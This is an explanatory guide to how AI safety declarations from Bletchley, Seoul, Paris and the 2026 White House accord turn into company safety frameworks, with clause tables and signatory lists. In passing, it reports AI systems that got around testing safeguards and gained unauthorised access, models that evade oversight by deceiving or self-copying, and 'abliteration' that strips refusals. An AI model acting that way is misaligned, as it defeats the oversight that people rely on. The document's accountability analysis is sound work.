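# How AI safety declarations become procedures inside AI companies, and how to trace it

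## The declarations, who signed them and what companies publish in response

An AI safety declaration is a joint public statement in which governments, companies, or both describe the risks of advanced AI and say what they will do about them. Governments and AI companies have signed several since 2023, none of them legally binding. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The dangers that recur in them are help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control.

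A commitment in a declaration is a specific thing that a signatory says it will do. Much of the surrounding text consists of statements of principle, references to earlier summits, or appeals to people who have not signed. AI companies also publish their own policies and test reports, and often present these as the way they carry out their commitments. Outsiders can check much of that claim because the signed text and many of the company documents are public. To do so, they need the correct text and the correct list of signatories, which is harder to establish than one would expect.

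### Who is doing the promising

Some declarations come from governments alone. These governments can be blunt about what they ask companies to do, but a company that ignores the request breaks no promise, because it did not sign.

Companies also sign pledges of their own, usually because a government hosting a summit invites them to. These pledges are the easiest to trace because each has few signers, who usually promise something within their control.

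When heads of government and chief executives sign the same declaration, it can be unclear who "we" refers to. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, the signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations", and the reader has to work out whether this commitment applies to Anthropic, the Norwegian government, or both.

The White House also got companies to sign voluntary pledges in 2023 and 2026, with no other government involved. These pledges fall slightly outside the definition of a declaration, but companies respond to them with much the same policies and staff, so it makes sense to trace them in the same way.

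### 2023 and 2024: severe risk

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first of the White House pledges. They told the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They also said they would guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September.

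On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks that Japan started during its G7 presidency that year. Its eleven actions include finding and reducing risks throughout a model's life and reporting publicly on its capabilities and limits. No company signed the code, but since 2025 companies have been able to report on how they apply it through a questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs for the G7.

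Two days after the code, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. As with the code, no company signed it. The governments agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that the developers of the most capable systems have a particularly strong responsibility for those systems' safety. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

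The next summit, in Seoul, produced one text for companies and another for governments. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each was to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it finds, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, gave the deadline as the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won’t release their models". The number of signatories later grew to twenty. The change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has an entry for additional organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

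Also in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to develop shared thresholds for when a frontier AI model's abilities would pose a severe risk without mitigation. Their two examples were a model that gives real help to people who want chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to have proposals ready to discuss in France. China took part in the talks but is not listed among the signatories, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the company commitments.

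### 2025 and early 2026: economic benefit

The French summit, called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The statement added no commitments for developers on severe risk. For anyone tracing company policy, the summit matters mainly because it was the deadline set at the Seoul summit.

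A year later the summit series moved to New Delhi, and its subject shifted further. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration on inclusive AI development. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, an account by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, gives the figure as 91. The declaration has seven pillars: skills, social access, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. On security, governments mostly pointed to a voluntary platform for sharing technical resources and good practice.

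Indian firms and global frontier developers signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Both promises are fairly easy to check, but neither is about stopping a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who hopes for binding international agreements, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained to Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" and that none of it had reached the official outcome.

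Some policymakers saw New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, where priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce. The company pledges suggest the same shift, as does the trade-fair atmosphere. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to say at what point a model becomes too dangerous, and in New Delhi in early 2026 they promised usage statistics. Seoul was therefore still the last summit in the series at which companies had promised anything specific about severe risk. A company that published a safety framework in 2025 and tied it to an international summit was most likely responding to the commitments made in Seoul.

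### Autumn 2026: severe risk again

The subject returned outside the summit series on 21 September 2026, when a group of national leaders issued a short appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their stated reason was that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

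The word "mandatory" can mislead here, because the Call is a request from governments. No company signed it, and it creates no duty to test anything. On the first day it had the support of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not joined.

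A week later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to several layers of internal and external checking. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

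House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord alongside Trump, called it a statement of principles, with commitments that are "voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories wrote, however, that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing some of these things in some form, or had promised them before. A practice that was running in August is therefore poor evidence that a text from late September had an effect.

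### The Paris Declaration and its several versions

On 9 November 2026, several governments and several frontier developers signed the same text, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and around fifty people joined by video. The signatories published versions of the declaration that do not match, which shows why anyone tracing a declaration should save a dated copy of the exact text.

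Governments published the declaration under different titles. The Élysée, as host, called it *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada called it *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The name "Paris Declaration" comes from the Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits "verification".

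The lists of names also differ, which is more serious. Canada listed six states and ten companies on the first day and noted that the declaration was still open to endorsement. The Dutch list, from the next morning, has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Someone working from the Canadian page would miss the British signature and might look for the policy behind a promise that Sakana AI may not have made. The Dutch list is later and safer to use.

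In their fairly short part of the text, the developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment probably goes furthest, since it covers models that the public never sees. They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. Finally, they undertake to work on a clear internal governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

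The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026), which added that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the Dutch list either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign. Macron nevertheless wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone.

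CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak, and it does lack shared risk limits. The objection is stronger because ministers in Seoul had agreed to develop such limits and to have proposals ready by early 2025. Five of the nine states on the Dutch list (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK) had signed the Seoul statement.

### Dumfries House, and which developer signed what

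The latest text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, has no signatures. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential discussions followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, published the outcome on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It listed participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. One of the ten principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Contributing did not commit the companies to following the principles, and the foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. There is little to trace yet, but that could change if Andy Burnham, the British prime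 minister, gets the global AI agreement that the UK wants from its coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

Newer declarations have not replaced older ones. The Paris signatories cite both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so a company that signed in Seoul still has to keep that promise. A tracer can therefore hold a developer to each declaration it signed. For the White House Accord, the table uses the names that Rugaber and colleagues reported.

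| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul commitments | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Declaration 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes, joined later | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cohere | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
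| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | no | yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a "yes" in every column. Seoul is the only text that all ten companies signed, so it is the natural basis for comparing them. The Paris shutdown promise can't be used to assess Google, which didn't sign it. If Google has a shutdown mechanism, it has one for other reasons.

### The company papers and the chain

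Companies respond to these texts mainly through a few kinds of document, the first of which is the safety framework. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must either halt or add stronger safeguards (measures that reduce misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model). Some developers must now publish such a policy by law, which makes it harder to tell whether they are responding to the declarations or to the law.

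A framework sets general rules, while a system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model. The company publishes the card with the model. In a periodic risk report, a company argues how large the combined risks from its models are. The report can therefore cover internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems before or without public release, which a card tied to a public launch may miss. When a company rewrites its framework, it may publish a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version. If it doesn't, anyone who has kept the old version can make one.

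A commitment can be traced through six links: the declaration's text, the company's policy, the person responsible, the checkpoint, the decision made there and any later revision. One example is the Paris promise about shutdown, with Anthropic as the signatory.

1. The text is the Dutch version of the declaration, with Anthropic's name under it. The promise extends to training and internal use.
2. The policy should be somewhere in the company's safety framework. A rule that only covers public release would fall short of the promise.
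3. Some person must have the authority to order the shutdown, and it matters whom that person reports to.
4. An evaluation gate is a point at which work may continue only after someone has reviewed a test result and signed off. If no test result could ever lead to a shutdown, the mechanism is just equipment.
5. The decision is what the company did with a real model when a result came in.
6. The revision is the next version of the policy, in which the rule may have become stricter, vaguer, or disappeared.

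Outsiders can usually see the text and the policy. Authority and gates are harder to see because much of that information stays inside the company. A gap in the public record may therefore mean that the company did nothing, or only that it didn't publish what it did.

Even visible decisions are sometimes difficult to attribute. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, one day before the White House Accord and six weeks before the Paris Declaration. At most, OpenAI was acting in anticipation of them. Its own framework and ordinary caution about a product that might fail in public are both more likely sources of the decision.

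## Breaking a commitment into clauses that can be checked

The Seoul commitments are little more than a page long, but a company can keep half of a sentence in them and break the other half, so asking whether it "complied with Seoul" is not much use. A tracer begins by splitting the text into clauses, which are the smallest parts of a commitment that someone can check separately.

Each clause gets the same entries: who must act, what they must do, what it applies to, the deadline, and any words that soften the promise. The last entry is the public evidence that would show whether the company did it. That entry is best written before opening the company's policy, because almost any long policy contains something that resembles the promise.

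Paragraph I, for example, has two clauses. Companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that released a model without assessing it would break the deployment clause. If it tested only finished models, it could still claim to have kept the training clause by arguing that earlier tests were not appropriate.

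### The eight Seoul paragraphs

The promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit appears in the opening lines and has the only calendar deadline in the document. The deadline in effect also covers thresholds, mitigations and procedures, because companies set those out in the framework. The companies added that their approaches might evolve with the science and that they would publicly explain any changes. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

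Eight numbered paragraphs follow under three headings: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). The table breaks down the UK government's original text of May 2024. The actor in every row is the signing company.

| Clause | Action and object | Deadline | Qualifying words | Evidence that the company did it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework on severe risks | French summit | none | A dated framework | No framework by 10 February 2025 |
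| Opening | Explain changes of approach, with reasons | When the approach changes | none | A public statement of reasons | An unexplained deletion |
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment | Before deployment | none | A system card with test results | A release with no assessment |
| I | Assess risks before and during training | Before and during training | "as appropriate" | Results from mid-training tests | Hard to establish |
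| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | French summit, through the framework | "unless adequately mitigated" | Thresholds in the framework | A framework with none |
| II | Check models against the thresholds, and how close they are | none | none | A result for each threshold | A card that skips a threshold |
| II | Take outside advice on thresholds, explain the choice, give examples | none | "should"; for governments, "as appropriate" | Named advisers, reasons, scenarios | A bare list of thresholds |
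| III | Describe the mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds | French summit, through the framework | "robust", for security controls | Safeguards matched to thresholds | Safeguards with no link to thresholds |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model meets a threshold | French summit, through the framework | none | A written procedure | No procedure |
| IV | Not develop or deploy if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Whenever this applies | "In the extreme" | A halted model | Work continued regardless |
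| V | Keep investing in assessment, thresholds and mitigations | Continuous | "as needed", for extra mitigations | New methods, spending figures | Old tests on much stronger models |
| VI | Review internal governance; assign roles and resources | Continuous | "sufficient" | A named officer, dated reviews | A vacant post |
| VII | Publish how it carries out paragraphs I to VI | none | Exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets | Regular reports | Silence without a reason |
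| VII | Share further detail privately with trusted actors | none | "should", "as appropriate" | Confirmation from a government | A government's denial |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess risks, the framework and adherence to it | none | "if at all" | An explanation, even "nobody does" | No explanation |

The main promises follow "They will", while many of the details use "should". So a company that chose its thresholds without consulting its government has ignored a recommendation but probably kept its promise.

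The object of the commitments, meaning the models they cover, also needs checking. They cover only frontier models, which, under the signatories' definition, must match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models lag behind can therefore argue that it has nothing to assess yet. For example, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the coding company Magic planned to start its full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models passed 50 per cent on a coding benchmark.

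Some clauses can be checked only in part, or not at all. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set aside paragraphs V and VI as "too meta to evaluate". That seems right for V, since almost any spending counts as continued investment. For VI, though, outsiders can check whether a company has named someone responsible, even if they can't tell whether that person has sufficient resources.

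The publication clause is the easiest to check, and companies have clearly broken it. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies. Of the 2023 White House pledges, only the one on public reporting gave the public any way to see what a company had done, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

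### One clause in full: not to develop or deploy

In paragraph IV, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the other seven paragraphs contains the verb "commit".

The UK government announced the commitments in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), whose opening summary made the promise sound stronger than it is. According to the summary, companies had promised to stop "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Thresholds appear only further down, and a reader who misses them might suppose that there is a common standard of what is sufficient.

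The promise requires a company to stop only if the company has set a threshold, judged that a model's risk reaches it, and judged that no mitigation would bring the risk back below it. The company makes all of these decisions itself. If two companies had equally dangerous models, one could therefore stop and the other continue, and both would have kept the promise.

The shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would have narrowed this gap. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published a single authoritative and generally accepted set by January 2026. It is also unclear whether the companies' own thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted soon after the summit. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches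 hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between that definition and OpenAI's capability thresholds. Readers can therefore tell which capabilities call for safeguards, but not how much risk OpenAI would tolerate.

Exact numbers make a threshold easier to check, but not necessarily strict. In the xAI policy that METR quoted in December 2025, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The policy also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty, so a model that was dishonest 45 per cent of the time would meet that threshold.

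The promise also needs to be split into deployment and development, because a company can stop deploying a model and keep developing it. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only the deployment conditions, and Cohere had neither. All four had signed in Seoul, so each had left at least half of this promise out of its policy. Even a policy that METR counted may include very little about halting. METR lists Nvidia's policy under development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the quoted passage includes nothing about when that would be.

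With the clause in this form, any of the following would be evidence of a breach:

- A company's own report puts a model above a threshold and concedes that safeguards do not bring the risk back below it, yet the company releases the model or goes on training it.
- A company releases a frontier model without assessing the remaining risk. Paragraph IV includes a promise to proceed only after such an assessment.
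- Internal records or testimony show that the company had judged the risk to be above the threshold and went ahead anyway.
- A company loosens or deletes a threshold after a model has reached it, carries on, and gives no public reasons.

An outside evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous might show that the company's assessment was poor. It would not be enough to show that the company broke its commitment, because the company could reply that the risk was tolerable by its own measure.

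A loosened threshold is harder to judge when the company gives reasons, because the commitments' opening lines allow approaches to evolve. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge in favour of more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that this was partly because unilateral commitments made little sense to the company "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic therefore appears to have complied with the clause on explaining changes, though that does not settle whether it still complies with paragraph IV. The companies allowed themselves to change how they meet the commitments, but a policy under which no test result could stop a model would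 be hard to defend as just another approach.

OpenAI came close to the trigger in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The version that METR quoted also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The evidence to look for was therefore a dated specification of those safeguards and any sign that work on Astra had continued without one.

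Even then, OpenAI could dispute that the halt applied. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and stated that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. Anyone judging what OpenAI did in early August needs the version of the framework that was in force then.

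### The developers' paragraph in the Paris Declaration

The verbs vary more in the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Developers "commit" to some things, "acknowledge" others and "recognize" the importance of others, but they promise to act only where they "commit". The table uses the Government of the Netherlands' version of the text.

| Verb | Object | Qualifying words | Could an outsider find it unfulfilled? |
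|---|---|---|---|
| commit to disclose | Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | none | Yes, if a developer releases a model and publishes nothing about it |
| commit to support | Evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; consistency with existing practices | Hardly ever |
| commit to implement | Fail-safe mechanisms, including in training and internal use | "within their control" | Only with inside information |
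| acknowledge | The risk that people remove safeguards | none | No |
| recognize the importance of | Risk management, monitoring, red-teaming and protected reporting lines | none | No |
| are committed to working on | A clear governance structure | "working on" | Only if a developer did nothing at all |

The disclosure clause is the most useful one for an outsider, although it sets no deadline and doesn't specify an audience. A developer could claim to have met it by disclosing a risk only to a government.

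In the shutdown clause, developers promise to have a mechanism but don't promise to use it. The examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a developer that can only restrict a model might claim to have complied. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have already downloaded, which is an important gap for signatories such as Mistral AI that publish the weights of some models.

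Developers recognise as important that internal governance "must mandate" continuous risk management and real-time monitoring of new capabilities. "Must mandate" is the strongest language here, but it follows "recognise", the weakest verb. Someone reading quickly could take this for a promise to monitor in real time. On governance, the developers promised only to work on a structure, and a few meetings might satisfy that.

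The qualifiers weaken the clause on independent evaluators the most. Suppose a signatory releases a model that no outsider has evaluated. An observer can establish that the model was released and that the developer supported no evaluation. To show a breach, the observer must also show that an evaluation was appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with existing practices. Nobody is assigned to decide these points, so the developer decides them. A developer that has never worked with outside evaluators can cite that as its existing practice.

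A tracer can still use the clause by comparing a developer's current conduct with its past conduct. A developer that supported an outside evaluation of one model and then released a more capable model without one would have trouble arguing that evaluating the second model was out of proportion to the risk. This wouldn't prove a breach, but it would give the developer something specific to explain.

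The sentence just above the developers' paragraph is firmer. In it, the signatories say "we commit" to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. It includes independent third-party evaluation and omits "where appropriate". If "we" includes the companies, they promised more here than in their own paragraph. But the sentence has little force in a country whose authorities have recognised no standard, and a company would surely cite the paragraph that names developers. It is safer to record both commitments and test companies against the weaker one.

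### The case for and against loose wording

Loose wording makes a text easier to sign. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the New Delhi declaration, which both the United States and China supported, contained no concrete commitments. The Seoul text is much more specific, but companies from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates could all sign it partly because each would set its own thresholds.

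Vagueness can also discourage governments from signing. When the UK declined to sign the statement at the French summit in February 2025, it objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. It also objected that the statement did not address national security.

The better argument for loose wording is that people were still learning what to promise. METR had only three company policies to compare in August 2024, and any common threshold would have been largely a guess then. In the UK government's press release, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Companies also differ, yet the White House pledges of 2023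 were essentially the same for every signatory, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that some pledges made little sense for certain companies.

Nobody can show that a loosely worded promise has been broken. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a single page that calls for "robust internal controls" and work with outside auditors. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A company with weak controls can call them robust, and the public has no agreed measure to show otherwise. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments, he said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

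A commitment can leave decisions to the company and still include duties that outsiders can check. In Seoul, companies could choose their own thresholds but had to publish a framework by a known date, so observers could count the eight that had not. Paragraph VIII also lets a company involve no outsiders, but the company has to explain how it involves them, "if at all". The Paris clause on evaluators does not require an explanation, but five of the nine companies on the Dutch list also signed in Seoul. If one of those five decides that an independent evaluation is not appropriate, a tracer can use paragraph VIII to ask for an explanation.

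## Finding the company policy and testing whether the declaration caused it

After listing the clauses, a tracer can look for the company document that addresses them. The Seoul signatories promised to publish one, but six published nothing and two published something different. Companies also chose their own titles, which makes the documents harder to find. Finding a policy doesn't show that the declaration caused it, because some companies had written theirs before the Seoul meeting.

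### Finding the right document

A search for "safety framework" misses most of these policies. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, only four have those words in the title. Magic has an AGI Readiness Policy, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework and Nvidia a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Policy titles and company names also change. Meta started with a Frontier AI Framework but had an Advanced AI Scaling Framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, now goes by Z.ai.

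Starting from an index is quicker. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to the published policies and lists the signatories that have none. The tracer should then save the company's own copy with its version number and date.

Companies revise these policies often, so it matters which version is checked. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions for Anthropic, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Checking whether Anthropic met the February 2025 deadline requires version 2.0, from October 2024. For OpenAI, the same check requires the original framework of December 2023, because the second version came out on 15 April 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

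For the Hiroshima code, the document to check is the company's answer to the OECD questionnaire, which the OECD publishes in full. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantial answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had filed none. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that covers its reporting duties under Californian and EU law. If a procedure appears only in that framework, the law is a better explanation for it than Seoul.

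Some companies publish their own accounts of how their policies match the declarations. Three days before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) described how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. Such accounts are useful leads, but they need checking. In its post, OpenAI called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed. It may have meant a separate agreement from the same summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen original Seoul signatories agreed at Bletchley to give deeper access to their models before release.

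### Who published, signatory by signatory

People often compare the twelve published policies METR lists with the twenty Seoul signatories. This makes sense only if all twelve companies signed, and they did. Ten are on the UK government's original list of sixteen signatories. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that joined later, along with the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

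METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition (METR, 2025), published a few weeks after the deadline, covered all twelve, although xAI's policy was still a draft. So at most eleven signatories had a finished framework on the day of the summit. The table shows each company's position in March 2025 and the latest evidence.

| Signatory | Home | March 2025 | Latest evidence |
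|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | published | version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | published | published, June 2026 |
| Google | US | published | published, June 2026 |
| Meta | US | published | published, June 2026 |
| xAI | US | draft only | published, June 2026 |
| Amazon | US | published | published, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | US | published | published, December 2025 |
| Nvidia | US | published | published, December 2025 |
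| Magic | US | published | published, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | published | published, December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | published | published, December 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | published | published, December 2025 |
| IBM | US | no framework | summary of existing practices, December 2025 |
| Samsung | South Korea | no framework | on-device framework only, December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | US | no framework | none, December 2025 |
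| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | no framework | none, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | no framework | none, June 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | no framework | none, June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | no framework | none, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | no framework | none, December 2025 |

The best available count for December 2026 is therefore still twelve of twenty companies with a framework. Mistral and Zhipu had not published one by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The entries for the other six companies without a framework are a year old and need rechecking before anyone cites them as current.

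A signatory's nationality predicts fairly well whether it published a framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories did, as did Cohere, the only Canadian one. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have one signatory that published and one that didn't. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, and neither did Mistral, the only European one.

The programme of the summit at which the deadline fell included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Outsiders had to check whether the companies had kept their promises.

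One of them, the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project (2025), graded the sixteen original signatories and announced the results on 19 February. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The reviewers found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. They gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic some credit for specifically addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive.

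This result is compatible with METR's count, though it looks harsher, because METR counted documents, while The Midas Project checked whether they contained what the companies had promised. Six of the original sixteen companies had no framework. If all six were among the ten failures, the other four had published at least a draft and still fell short. However, the grades are one campaigning group's judgement, and the number of failures depends on how finely one divides the promise.

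### When the policy is missing, late or something else

Anyone who finds no policy should record where and when they looked, then ask the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies in a survey that let Seoul signatories choose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Zhipu returned the institute's 2026 survey and Mistral did not, so the finding about Zhipu is probably a little firmer than the one about Mistral.

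A company without a framework may still take the risk seriously. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it by June 2026. The institute's reviewers thought that Zhipu mostly deferred to its own government on extreme risks, which might explain the missing framework. But Zhipu had promised one, and domestic regulation does not give outsiders a framework to read.

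A company that says it has nothing to put in a framework because it builds no frontier models can still write down what it will do when it reaches the frontier. Magic published a policy even though it had put off its full set of tests, and METR offers an example framework for companies behind the frontier.

Mistral would have particular trouble with this reply. It launched Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 under the heading "Frontier performance". Mistral reported that the model ranked in the top five on an independent cybersecurity index and scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities. The company had cybersecurity firms, selected partners and state authorities red-team the model, then released the weights by the end of the month. A safety framework would describe this kind of testing, but without a published threshold, outsiders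 can't tell what result would have led Mistral to keep the weights private.

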